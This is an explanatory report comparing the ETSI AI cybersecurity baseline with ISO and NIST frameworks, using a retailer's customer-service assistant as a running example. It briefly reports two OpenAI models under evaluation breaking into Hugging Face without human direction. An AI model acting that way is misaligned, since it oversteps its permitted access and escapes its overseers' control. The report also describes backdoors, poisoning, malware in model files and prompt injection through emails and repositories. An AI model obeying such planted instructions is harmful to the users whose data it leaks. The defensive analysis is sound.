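# Cybersecurity standards for AI supply chains: how baseline requirements compare with ISO, NIST and other frameworks

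## What is an AI supply chain, and what kinds of standard apply to it?

An AI supply chain consists of the organisations and components (data, models, software and services) that an AI system depends on. The term comes from ordinary software, where a single program may use hundreds of packages that outside developers maintain. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a study of security problems that developers report, includes models, datasets and specialised development platforms in the AI supply chain, along with code.

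Few organisations that use AI make all these parts themselves. Most take a model that another company trained and connect it to services that others run. Standards bodies and governments have responded with documents on how to secure the resulting systems. The main one for this report is the European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, which the standards body ETSI published in December 2025. Others come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These documents differ in kind as well as in content.

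### One assistant and its suppliers

Suppose an online retailer wants an assistant for its customer-service staff. It downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, from a public hub. It fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on its own customer records. It then deploys the assistant, which can read incoming email and query the order database through other companies' tools.

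The chain begins with the training data of the original model. The model's developer chooses the sources but does not control their content, because developers of large models collect text and images from a great many websites. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning describes how an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace the original pages with malicious content. Tampering with a small share of the total data can be enough for the attack to work. The firm in the example sees none of this, and problems in a dataset can spread to more models than anyone can trace. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) recalls that the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion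 samples. Nobody could list all the image generators derived from it.

Training turns the data into weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. The developer, or whoever last modified and re-uploaded the weights, controls them. An attacker can offer a model with hidden behaviour built in and wait for people to download it. NIST cites experiments in which such behaviour survived both fine-tuning and extra safety training, so the firm's own fine-tuning would not reliably remove it.

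The firm gets the weights from a hub, most likely Hugging Face, where the uploader controls the files and Hugging Face controls the platform. For *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories there and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads between them. That is a very low rate, though a scan can only find malware in the places it checks. The main campaign hid a remote access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of a Windows computer, at the end of the model files. The attackers later altered the chat template, which formats each prompt for the model, so that the model would print the command that unpacks the trojan. In February 2024, other researchers disclosed roughly a hundred models on the same hub that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

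Attackers can also target the hub itself. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that two OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without human direction. An intruder with enough access to a hub could replace files for everyone who downloads them. Control of a hub can also pass to a new owner. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions Nvidia's purchase of the platform.

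The firm needs software libraries to load, train and run the model, and thousands of different maintainers control them. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a typical set of 48 open-source projects and counted 4,664 direct dependencies. Including indirect dependencies, the total was 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. Early in 2026, attackers compromised the automated build process of one such library, LiteLLM, and published a release that stole cloud credentials and access keys. A valid signature was no protection because the legitimate build system had produced the release. Known flaws are a more routine problem. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research showing that projects built on language models often depend on packages with published vulnerabilities.

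The firm owns the fine-tuning data but does not fully control what it contains. Customers wrote many of the emails and complaints in those records, so an attacker who poses as a customer can plant text there before training begins. Models also memorise some of their training data, and a well-chosen query may reveal a customer's details.

For hosting, the firm rents servers from a cloud company, which controls the machines and often supplies their base software. Someone who breaks in here could copy the fine-tuned weights or read the mail. They could also change the routing settings to send requests to a different model, leaving the file that the firm tested and approved unchanged.

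The last components are the tools. Their suppliers control the code that connects the assistant to the mailbox and the database, and anyone with an email address can control some of what arrives through it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), on a widely used standard for such connections, describes a nearly identical case. A customer-support agent reads outside messages, has access to internal data and can send data out. An attacker who cannot reach the database writes a message telling the agent to fetch the records and pass them on. Attackers have already done this with code. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the same protocol, describes how they put files with hidden instructions in public GitHub repositories, which caused an agent to leak data from private ones.

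Under ETSI's definitions, a Developer creates or adapts a model or system, a System Operator deploys and maintains it, and a Data Custodian controls the permissions and integrity of its data. The firm is all three. Fine-tuning somebody else's model makes it a Developer, with a Developer's duties, even though it might think of itself as only a user.

### What ordinary software security does not cover

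A competent programmer can work out what source code will do by reading it, but nobody can do this with a model's weights. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish "symbolic" artefacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour follows from their contents, from "trained" artefacts, whose behaviour cannot be determined by inspection alone.

For a related reason, the usual check on a software supplier works less well for AI models. With conventional software, an independent party with the right tools can rebuild the program from the same source and compare the two results bit by bit; a mismatch reveals tampering. But training a model twice by the same procedure gives different weights even without tampering, because the order in which processors finish their work and the rounding of numbers vary from run to run, and these small differences compound over millions of steps. The firm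 can use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, to confirm that it received the file the developer published, but not to check how the developer made it. If an attacker had taken over the developer's training cluster, the poisoned model would still pass the hash check.

The buyer also rarely sees the training data, which largely determines how a model behaves, whereas the behaviour of most software is in its code. A firm that cannot examine the data has to rely on what the developer chooses to disclose.

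A model can also change without a new installation. If a company uses a model through a provider's online interface, the provider can replace it at any time. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, while customers had no earlier version to return to and no public record of changes. The firm in the example avoids this for its main model because it holds its own copy of the weights, but it doesn't control its tools, which their suppliers can update at any time.

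Researchers disagree about how much existing security practice carries over to AI. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends importing mature software-security methods (signed files, dependency scanning, isolated loading and component inventories), but Cesarano and Monperrus write that the mechanisms which protect traditional software "do not transfer to AI systems". Each position holds for part of the supply chain. Conventional scanning can catch a trojan at the end of a model file, and the LiteLLM compromise was entirely a software attack. But the older methods give little help against hidden behaviour in a model's weights.

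### Four attacks

Data poisoning means inserting malicious data into training data to change how a model behaves. An early public case was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so ordinary use will not expose it. An attacker can create a backdoor by poisoning the training data or by altering the model's weights directly.

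Model theft means taking a model, or making a working imitation of it, without the owner's permission. An intruder may copy the weights. An attacker with only a customer's access may instead send many queries and use the answers to build a model that performs about as well, which NIST calls model extraction. In the example, the original model is free to download, so an attacker would target the fine-tuned version and any customer details it has memorised.

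In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as an email or a web page, and the system follows them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) treats this as a failure of authority, because a web page's author may decide what the page contains but has no right to direct a visitor's AI agent. The technical cause, according to NIST, is that a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. A similar flaw allows SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

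These definitions are reasonably stable, but the catalogue around them is still growing. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026) is a draft successor to NIST's taxonomy, published in November 2026 with comments due by 18 December.

### Five kinds of document

Documents that set rules for AI supply chains can look similar but do quite different jobs. Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, compares a law, a piece of guidance and a management system standard by asking what each governs, whether it is binding and what evidence it produces. The same questions work for baseline requirements and control catalogues.

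| Kind of document | What it governs | Does it bind? | Evidence it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, such as ETSI EN 304 223 | A product: AI models and systems, through duties on those who build and run them | No, unless a contract or a rule adopts it | An assessment against the individual requirements |
| Management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation: its policies, responsibilities and reviews | No, unless a contract or a rule adopts it | A certificate from an accredited body, with an audit trail |
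| Guidance, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A process: how to find, measure and manage risk | No | The organisation's own records; no certificate |
| Control catalogue | Particular safeguards, which an organisation selects for a system or process | Only where a law, contract or internal policy requires it | A record of the chosen controls and of tests on them |
| Law, such as the EU AI Act | AI systems according to their intended purpose, and those who supply or use them | Yes | Technical documentation and, for high-risk systems, a conformity assessment |

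The column on what each kind of standard governs matters most in practice. If the firm holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an accredited auditor has confirmed that it runs a proper system for managing AI, which may well include a procedure for vetting suppliers. The auditor has not examined the assistant's weights, so the firm could hold the certificate even if they contained a backdoor. An assessment against a baseline examines the assistant more directly, but it covers only that system and becomes less relevant as the firm changes it.

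Baselines and control catalogues are both lists of security measures. A baseline sets a minimum that everyone in its scope should reach, while a catalogue is longer and lets an organisation pick the measures its own risks call for. Documents do not always fit one type. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a small catalogue of 38 controls in an annex, and the ETSI baseline is about AI systems but also requires organisations to train their staff.

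The EU AI Act is a law, and most of its duties depend on what a system is used for. An assistant that answers questions about orders would probably fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, but using the same model to sort job applications would probably fall within it. The duties for high-risk uses will apply from 2 December 2027, after EU legislators postponed them in 2026. Fines under the Act can reach 7% of global turnover. The voluntary documents carry no fines, though a large customer can write any of them into a contract. Dhiman notes that US agencies increasingly expect suppliers to follow NIST's framework, including in procurement.

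### "Shall", "should" and two kinds of reference

Standards use a few ordinary verbs in a strict sense. "Shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation has to meet to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, which an organisation may decline and still conform. ETSI bans "must" from its documents, except in direct citation, to keep this distinction clear.

The choice between "shall" and "should" can make a big difference. Under the ETSI standard, Developers "shall" document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how they used it. The record "should" include at least the source, such as the address of each scraped page, and the date and time of collection. The developer of the firm's model could therefore conform by describing its sources in general terms, without listing addresses. But if a web page turned out to be poisoned, anyone checking whether it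 had gone into the model would need that list.

References to other documents divide along similar lines. A normative reference names a document needed to apply the standard, and its contents in effect become part of the requirements. An informative reference offers background or help. The ETSI standard marks its section on normative references "Not applicable" and lists 25 informative references, including ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing information security, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. ETSI states that none of the 25 is necessary for conformance. Many of them appear again at the start of individual principles, where a reader could easily take them to mean that the documents are equivalent. They are pointers to related reading, and a firm that has followed all of them still has to meet ETSI's own requirements.

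## What does the ETSI baseline require?

The ETSI baseline contains 72 numbered provisions under 13 principles. Forty-nine of them are requirements and 23 are recommendations. Nearly all the wording comes from a voluntary code that the UK government published in January 2025. The government's first draft of that code was stricter in several places, especially on suppliers.

### From guidelines to European Standard

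In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidelines for developing AI systems securely, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) based a draft code on these guidelines and published it in May 2024 in *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The draft had 12 principles, each addressed to particular organisations in the supply chain.

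DSIT's case for intervening rested largely on how little buyers knew about AI security. In a survey of 350 UK businesses that used AI or were considering it, 47% had no cybersecurity practices specific to AI and another 13% were unsure. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build in particular security features, 39% said no and a third did not know. Customers like these put little pressure on suppliers. There was less evidence of actual harm. A risk assessment that DSIT commissioned found 22 examples of attacks on AI, but only a few were real incidents and the rest were demonstrations.

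DSIT considered stronger measures but did not adopt them, because it wanted more evidence before regulating and thought industry should lead any certification scheme. It also dropped the idea of a guide that AI companies would fill in to tell customers how they had secured a product, because of the burden on the companies and possible legal liability.

The final version, DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), came out on 31 January 2025 and added a thirteenth principle on disposing of data and models. DSIT then took the text to ETSI. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) explains that the department chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI published the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and adopted it as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December.

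Each of the 72 provisions in the European Standard is nearly the same as its counterpart in the UK Code and uses the same "shall" or "should". ETSI's earlier technical specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), listed 21 outside documents as normative references. Read literally, this required an organisation to work with Cisco's responsible AI framework, a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and both the second draft and the final text of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The European Standard makes all 21 references informative. It also defines System Operator more broadly than the UK Code does, to include organisations responsible for a system's ongoing maintenance.

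The ETSI baseline still contains at least one drafting slip. A provision on checking data refers readers to clause 5.2.2 for the rules on open source, but that clause contains no such rules. The reference dates from the 2024 draft, and DSIT had already removed it from the UK Code.

A technical specification needs only the approval of ETSI's technical committee. A European Standard also needs the votes of national standards organisations, and the approval procedure for this one ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025. Each national body then had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the text and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Estonia's edition, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (EVS, 2025), has been valid since 31 December 2025. These duties fall only on standards bodies, so a firm in Estonia may still ignore the standard. Adoption as a European Standard does not by itself give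 the text force under EU law.

### Roles, phases and principles

The principles follow an AI system through five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians carry almost all the duties, including informing and protecting two other groups, End-users and Affected Entities. End-users are the employees and consumers who use a system, and their only duty is to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access. Affected Entities, despite their name, are people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. If a retailer's AI assistant reads a shopper's complaint, the shopper is directly affected by the assistant but does not use it, so she appears to belong to neither group.

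Hubs such as Hugging Face are also hard to classify. In the UK Code's table of typical cases, DSIT describes organisations that offer models without developing or deploying them as "not likely to be in scope", but ETSI left the table out. Data Custodian is the closest of ETSI's roles, if hosting a dataset counts as controlling its integrity.

The table below sorts the provisions by their strongest verb. Four of the 49 requirements also contain a recommendation.

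| Phase | Principle | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats and risks | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as function | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
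| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with End-users and Affected Entities | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates, patches and mitigations | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |
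| **Total** | | **49** | **23** |

Design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions. In the design phase, the retailer has to give its staff AI security training suited to their jobs. It has to write down why it wants an assistant and what the security risks are, and limit the assistant's access to the mailbox and order database to what it needs. If the assistant handles only text but the downloaded model can also process images, the retailer has to manage the risk from the unused ability. Human oversight is mostly a recommendation, but it becomes a requirement when a firm relies on it to control a risk, for example by having staff approve every refund. The firm then has to build and maintain technical measures that make the oversight work.

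The development phase includes an inventory of assets, a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and tested plans for incidents and recovery. The retailer must keep the customer records it used for fine-tuning inside its training and development environments. It must also test the assistant before deployment, though independent testers are only recommended. DSIT's 2024 draft had recommended red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. DSIT removed that recommendation after some respondents called the testing rules too prescriptive, noting that red teaming has no agreed international framework.

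At deployment, the retailer must tell its staff where their data goes and how the assistant may fail. The maintenance phase covers updates and monitoring, and is the only phase with more recommendations than requirements. At the end of a model's life, the retailer must involve the Data Custodian and securely delete the relevant data and configuration details.

The number of "shalls" is a poor guide to how demanding the baseline is. Developers and System Operators "shall ensure" that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. Read literally, this is a promise that nobody who deploys a language model can make, and ETSI acknowledges under the next principle that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk whatever controls an organisation applies. ETSI sets no required level of resistance, so an assessor would have to decide how much is enough. The requirement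 to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy is far less demanding, but anyone can quickly check whether a firm has met it.

### The supply-chain provisions

Thirteen provisions deal most directly with what passes between suppliers and their customers. Two are under Principle 2, six make up Principle 7 and five are under Principle 8. ETSI numbers them by clause, so 5.2.3-2.1 is the first sub-provision of provision 2 in clause 5.2.3.

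The retailer starts by choosing a model, software libraries and tools. These are external components, so 5.1.2-4 requires a risk assessment and due diligence that cover AI-specific risks. The retailer carries these out in line with its existing software development processes, so a bank with strict processes will check a component more thoroughly than a shop that has never vetted a library. DSIT's 2024 draft suggested scanning third-party models and loading them in isolation, which might catch a trojan at the end of a model file. That suggestion was optional, and the final provisions do not include it.

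Under provision 5.1.2-7, the retailer "shall" carry out due diligence on each company it works with, such as its cloud host and tool suppliers, and "should" ensure that the company follows the standard. A small shop can hardly dictate terms to a large cloud company, so a requirement to ensure this might have been impossible to meet. But because the provision uses "should", the retailer could learn that a tool supplier follows none of the 72 provisions, connect the tool to its mailbox and still conform, provided that it had assessed the risk.

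Principle 7 opens with a general duty (5.2.3-1) to follow secure software supply chain processes, but ETSI does not specify which ones. It cites CISA's material on software bills of materials (lists of the components in a program) only as further reading. A retailer that pins every library to a version it has reviewed could claim to follow such processes, but a retailer that just keeps a list of its libraries probably could too. DSIT's draft would have made firms hold their AI suppliers to the same security requirements as their other software suppliers. DSIT scaled this back for consistency with other frameworks.

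The next provision, 5.2.3-2, leaves the most discretion. Suppose the retailer finds two suitable models on the hub. One comes with a description of its training data and test results. The other handles complaints better, but its uploader has published only the weights and a name. The retailer may pick the undocumented model if it can justify the decision in writing. ETSI gives the lack of another supplier as an example of a justification, but does not rule out cost or convenience. It also does not define "well-documented" or "secured", so a firm satisfied with a one-paragraph description may never need a justification.

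In DSIT's 2024 draft, this provision was an exception to a recommendation that firms acquire well-secured and well-documented components from verified developers. Anyone who did otherwise had to explain why. DSIT has since dropped the recommendation but kept the duty to explain, which it moved from Developers to System Operators. As a result, a software company that builds a product on an undocumented model and leaves its customers to run it no longer has to write down its reasons.

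Two further duties apply when a firm does use such a model. Under 5.2.3-2.1, Developers and System Operators must assess the risks and apply mitigating controls. The retailer might give the assistant read-only access to the order database and have a person approve each outgoing message. Under 5.2.3-2.2, the System Operator has to share the documentation with End-users in an accessible way. The retailer would have to tell its customer-service staff that the assistant runs on a poorly documented model, and why. This disclosure may deter a firm more than the written justification, which could otherwise go unread. The retailer does not have to give the same notice to the customers whose emails the assistant reads, because they are not End-users.

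Provision 5.2.3-3, which DSIT added after the consultation, requires Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use. This gives the buyer a reason to check the supplier's test results, which is useful when a file may have changed since the original developer tested it. However, the provision does not specify which evaluations to run or what result counts as a pass. If the developer published only scores for general knowledge and arithmetic, the retailer could repeat those tests and learn nothing about security. The undocumented model may have no earlier evaluation to repeat.

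Provision 5.2.3-4, the last in Principle 7, requires System Operators to tell End-users before updating a model. The retailer can do this easily because it holds its own copy of the weights. A firm that uses a model through a provider's online interface can announce only the changes it knows about, and Principle 7 does not require the provider to notify it of changes.

Principle 8 covers what suppliers document and disclose. Under 5.2.4-1, a Developer "shall" document its system design and its plans for maintenance after deployment, and "should" make the documentation available to System Operators and Data Custodians. DSIT chose "should" for disclosure because some Developers might face difficulties. Provision 5.2.4-1.1 recommends, but does not require, that the documentation include the sources of training data, the intended scope and limitations, the guardrails and the likely failures.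 The retailer must therefore investigate suppliers that have no firm duty to tell it much. The guide for customers that DSIT rejected in 2024 might have filled some of this gap.

Hashes are an exception, because developers "shall" release them for any model components they make available to others (5.2.4-1.2). The draft only recommended this. Principle 5 also requires the retailer to have processes to authenticate its assets, so the retailer has a reason to check the file it downloaded against the hash. A match gives no assurance about how the model was trained.

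The final two provisions concern public training data. Developers must record where the data came from (5.2.4-2), but recording page addresses and collection dates is only recommended (5.2.4-2.1). The 2024 draft also required developers and those responsible for data to validate that public training data would not compromise their security, and recommended continual monitoring of the sources. ETSI reasons that developers are likely to discover poisoning only after training, "if at all", which makes a record of sources more realistic than a guarantee of clean data. The change still shifts effort from preventing attacks to investigating them.

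These two provisions do not cover the retailer's own fine-tuning data, because private emails are not a public source. Instead, under Principle 5, Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators have to check and sanitise data when they design a model and when they revise it in response to user feedback. Before training, the retailer therefore has to check complaints for text planted by an attacker, but the baseline gives no instructions for doing so.

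### What respondents to the UK consultation wanted

DSIT received 123 responses, about two-thirds of them from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who gave a view on the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 80% agreed and 11% did not. At least 83% supported each of the 12 draft principles. BCS (2024), the British professional body for computing, agreed with the main principles, and techUK, a trade association with over 1,000 member companies, welcomed the government's aims.

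Supply-chain security had the lowest support of any principle, at 83%, but this was close to the 90% for staff awareness, the most popular. Only 8% opposed the supply-chain principle. Respondents asked for changes to its wording and more guidance, and a few found it too burdensome.

Respondents were less sure that the text gave organisations enough to work with. Only 45% thought the draft contained enough detail to improve security, while 32% thought it did not and 23% didn't know. DSIT called the 45% "a majority", although it was less than half, and declined to add more detailed sub-provisions because it did not want the Code to be prescriptive. Instead, it commissioned Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which works through scenarios and examples of practical solutions. The examples are not exhaustive, and organisations do not have to follow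 the guide to conform.

Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about cost, 62% expected the requirements to have financial or other effects on them. DSIT asked for figures, but very few respondents supplied any. Some worried about finding people with the right skills, and others agreed with DSIT that regulation would be a burden, particularly for smaller companies. DSIT replied that good security costs less than a successful attack, that ETSI's standards are free, and that it had written the guide with small and medium-sized firms in mind. The argument about cost is plausible for a company with a lot to lose, but respondents gave DSIT no figures to test it for a small one. The finished standard has no lighter tier for small firms. A ten-person retailer that fine-tunes a model takes on the same duties as a bank would, those of a Developer, a System Operator and a Data Custodian.

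Respondents repeatedly called for the requirements to be made mandatory, including some of the 11% who rejected the plan. A few asked for a certification scheme, or for the government to promote the Code through its own purchasing. DSIT replied that most respondents had backed a voluntary approach, and that it would focus on an international standard first. It said it was talking to certification firms and colleagues in procurement, but it promised neither measure.

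DSIT widened the definition of Developer to include anyone who adapts a model, and said this was to reflect the open-source market. It also dropped a draft requirement to tell End-users about new model functions and let them opt out, because respondents said this would be hard to do with open-source software. DSIT acknowledged that some Developer requirements might not apply to open-source models and left the details to the guide. The ETSI standard also notes that some provisions are "less applicable" to systems that involve open-source models, but it does not list them, and its use of "shall" allows no exception for less applicable requirements.

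The definition of Developer includes individuals, so a student who adapts an open-weight model and uploads the result for others to use must publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, maintain an incident plan and provide security patches where possible. Few hobbyists will do any of this, so a retailer that wants to use the student's model will probably have to rely on provision 5.2.3-2 and document why it used the model anyway.

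## What do the ISO standards require?

The ETSI baseline sets requirements for individual AI systems. ISO, which develops its computing standards jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers the same topics in several documents, most of them about organisations.

| Standard | Subject | Requirements or guidance | Can an organisation get a certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
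| ISO/IEC 27001:2022 | Managing information security | Requirements, with 93 reference controls | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | Managing the development, supply and use of AI | Requirements, with 38 reference controls | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27090:2026 | Security threats specific to AI systems | Guidance | No |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Auditing and certifying AI management systems | Requirements for certifiers | No, though an accreditation body can use it to assess a certifier |

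### Managing security and managing AI

ISO/IEC 27001 is the most general of the four. An organisation that adopts it identifies the risks to its information, chooses controls to reduce them and keeps reviewing whether they work. The aim is to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information (ISO, 2022). Annex A lists the reference controls. *ISO 27001*, a summary by the compliance company Bright Defense, counts 93, down from 114 in the 2013 edition, which organisations had to stop using by 31 October 2025.

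Five of the controls deal with suppliers. Control 5.19 requires a process for managing the risks from suppliers' products and services, and 5.20 requires the organisation to agree security terms with each supplier. Control 5.21 extends risk management to the technology supply chain, including the suppliers' own suppliers. Control 5.22 requires the organisation to review its suppliers regularly and manage changes to their services, and 5.23 covers cloud services from purchase to exit.

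These controls suit the retailer's dealings with its cloud host, where there is a contract and a service to review, but they are a poor fit for the model it downloaded. If a student uploaded the weights under a free licence, the retailer has nobody to agree security terms with. It can still treat the download as a supply-chain risk under control 5.21, but that control includes no guidance on examining weights or training data.

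In *Interplay of ISMS and AIMS in context of the EU AI Act*, Pötsch (2024) tried to describe typical AI systems using the existing modules of Germany's national information security framework, which is compatible with ISO 27001 and more detailed. The modules on cloud use, outsourcing, backups and data protection applied, and he proposed four new ones on AI governance, data, models and platforms. This was a comparison on paper, but it suggests that an ISO 27001 programme covers much of what surrounds a model and rather little of the model itself.

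ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management more broadly, including fairness, transparency and safety as well as security. It has the same clause structure as 27001, so a firm can run the two as a single management system. Its reference controls fall under nine objectives, and a few of them concern the supply chain directly:

- Control A.7.5 requires a documented process for recording the provenance of the data used in AI systems. Unlike ETSI's provisions on public training data, it also covers private data such as the retailer's customer emails.
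- Control A.10.2 requires the organisation to divide responsibilities for an AI system among itself, its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties.
- Control A.10.3 requires a process to ensure that what the organisation gets from suppliers fits its own approach to responsible AI.
- Control A.10.4 requires that approach to take account of customers' expectations and needs.

The supplier control is flexible. If the retailer's approach to responsible AI permits undocumented models, a process that accepts them is consistent with the control.

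According to AI Era's guide *ISO/IEC 42001*, 42001 leaves technical security controls to 27001. Pötsch finds that ISO has not clearly defined where one management system ends and the other begins. The retailer would notice this when preparing its fine-tuning data. Text that an attacker has planted in a complaint threatens both the integrity of information, which 27001 covers, and data quality, which 42001 covers. If different people run the two systems, each may assume that the other is checking for it.

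### Threats specific to AI

ISO/IEC 27090 is meant to supply the knowledge of AI attacks that the two management standards lack. It applies to organisations of any size that develop or use AI systems. A committee began work on it in 2022. ISO published it on 14 October 2026, according to Serbia's catalogue entry, ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026). Britain's BSI lists the same edition in *BS ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026).

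According to *ISO/IEC 27090*, a page by the information-security consultancy IsecT, the standard covers at least a dozen threats. They include data and model poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, all of which the retailer's assistant faces. In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input that the model misreads, such as a fraudulent refund request worded to look routine. Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and model inversion means reconstructing such data from the model's behaviour. In output injection, the model's answer carries something harmful, such as a script, into the program that receives it.

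Each threat gets about a page, which describes the attack, its possible consequences and ways to detect and mitigate it. The retailer could use the page on prompt injection in a risk assessment almost unchanged. A separate clause covers how mitigations affect one another and other threats. Defences can conflict. For example, training a model to resist misleading inputs can make it easier to tell whose records were used to train it.

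Annexes match attacks to life-cycle stages and to the assets at risk, and describe AI versions of conventional attacks. Another covers federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

IsecT questions the emphasis on detection, which seems to imply that a control can only respond to an attack somebody has noticed. Many controls don't depend on detection. For example, if the retailer gives the assistant read-only access to the order database, a malicious email can't make it change an order, even if nobody spots the email.

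The title and scope of ISO/IEC 27090 changed between the 2025 draft and the published edition. The draft's title began "Guidance for addressing security threats", and its scope, in ANSI's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090:2025* (2025), was "security threats and failures". After voting on the draft closed on 10 July 2025, ISO replaced "failures" with "compromises" and limited the scope to threats "specific to" AI systems. The title of the final draft, which ISO registered in March 2026 and ISS lists in *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026), still began with "Guidance for", but the published edition's title does not.

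Even without those words, the document offers recommendations rather than requirements. Its stated objective, which IsecT quotes in a notice of publication, is to identify "recommended measures". The change from "failures" to "compromises" may matter more, because a compromise usually involves an attacker, while a failure can be an accident. But ISO may just have wanted a clearer term. IsecT had complained in the 2025 version of its *ISO/IEC 27090* that "security failures" could mean vulnerabilities, broken controls or incidents.

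The 2025 version of IsecT's page also did not list prompt injection as a threat, but the current page does. Both lists give only examples, so ISO may not have added the topic between drafts.

IsecT's main criticism in *AI security standard 27090* (June 2026) is that 27090 deals almost entirely with deliberate attacks by capable outsiders. The standard largely omits design flaws, bugs, power problems and malicious insiders, and harm to anyone other than the system's owner. IsecT argues that at least some later developments in AI were predictable when the project began, in the year ChatGPT appeared. It does not explain the narrow focus, but it concedes that it is extremely hard to standardise a field that changes daily when an ISO standard takes three years or more.

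The criticism is weakest on insiders, because an employee who poisons the retailer's fine-tuning data uses much the same method as an outsider, and many of the same defences should help. It is stronger on accidents. For example, a member of staff might leave card numbers in the fine-tuning data, and the assistant might later repeat one to a stranger. The risk assessments in 27001 and 42001 are broad enough to include this. Annex C of 42001 also lists sources of risk that need no attacker, such as a model's performance drifting over time, as Dhiman notes. But the retailer would have to identify the problem on its own, without the page of practical advice that 27090 gives for an attack.

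No organisation can get a certificate for following 27090, because it is guidance and contains no requirements for an auditor to check. ANSI (2010), the US standards body, gave the same reason for ISO 26000, a guidance standard on social responsibility. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also treats 27090 as guidance, which brings no presumption of conformity with EU law.

### How certification works

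ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. Separate companies, called certification bodies, carry out the audits. An accreditation body can confirm that a certification body is competent, but accreditation is voluntary.

Suppose the retailer wants a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. It starts by setting the scope, deciding and recording which parts of the business and which uses of AI the management system covers. The opening clauses, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, require the retailer to consider its own circumstances and the needs of customers, regulators and others, but let it choose what to cover. It could include the customer-service assistant and leave out a demand-forecasting tool.

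Next, the retailer assesses its risks. It sets criteria for acceptable risk, then estimates how likely each problem is and how it would affect the company, individuals and society. The method has to be consistent enough that repeated assessments give comparable results.

The retailer then chooses its controls and compares them with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any necessary ones. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including them and for excluding any Annex A controls. An organisation can exclude an Annex A control if it judges from its risk assessment that the control is unnecessary, even though the annex uses the word "shall". It can also add controls from elsewhere, so 27090 can indirectly affect certification. If the retailer adopts a defence against prompt injection from 27090 and lists it as necessary,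 the auditor has a reason to check that it is in place. A manager must approve the plan for treating the risks and accept any remaining risk.

Before the certifier arrives, the retailer audits itself and its senior managers review the results. ISO-Docs' *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management System Standard*, a guide from a seller of compliance documents, describes a two-stage external audit. Auditors first read the retailer's documents, then check whether staff follow them, usually through interviews and a sample of records. If the auditors find a failure to meet a requirement, the retailer has to correct it. A certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a full audit for renewal.

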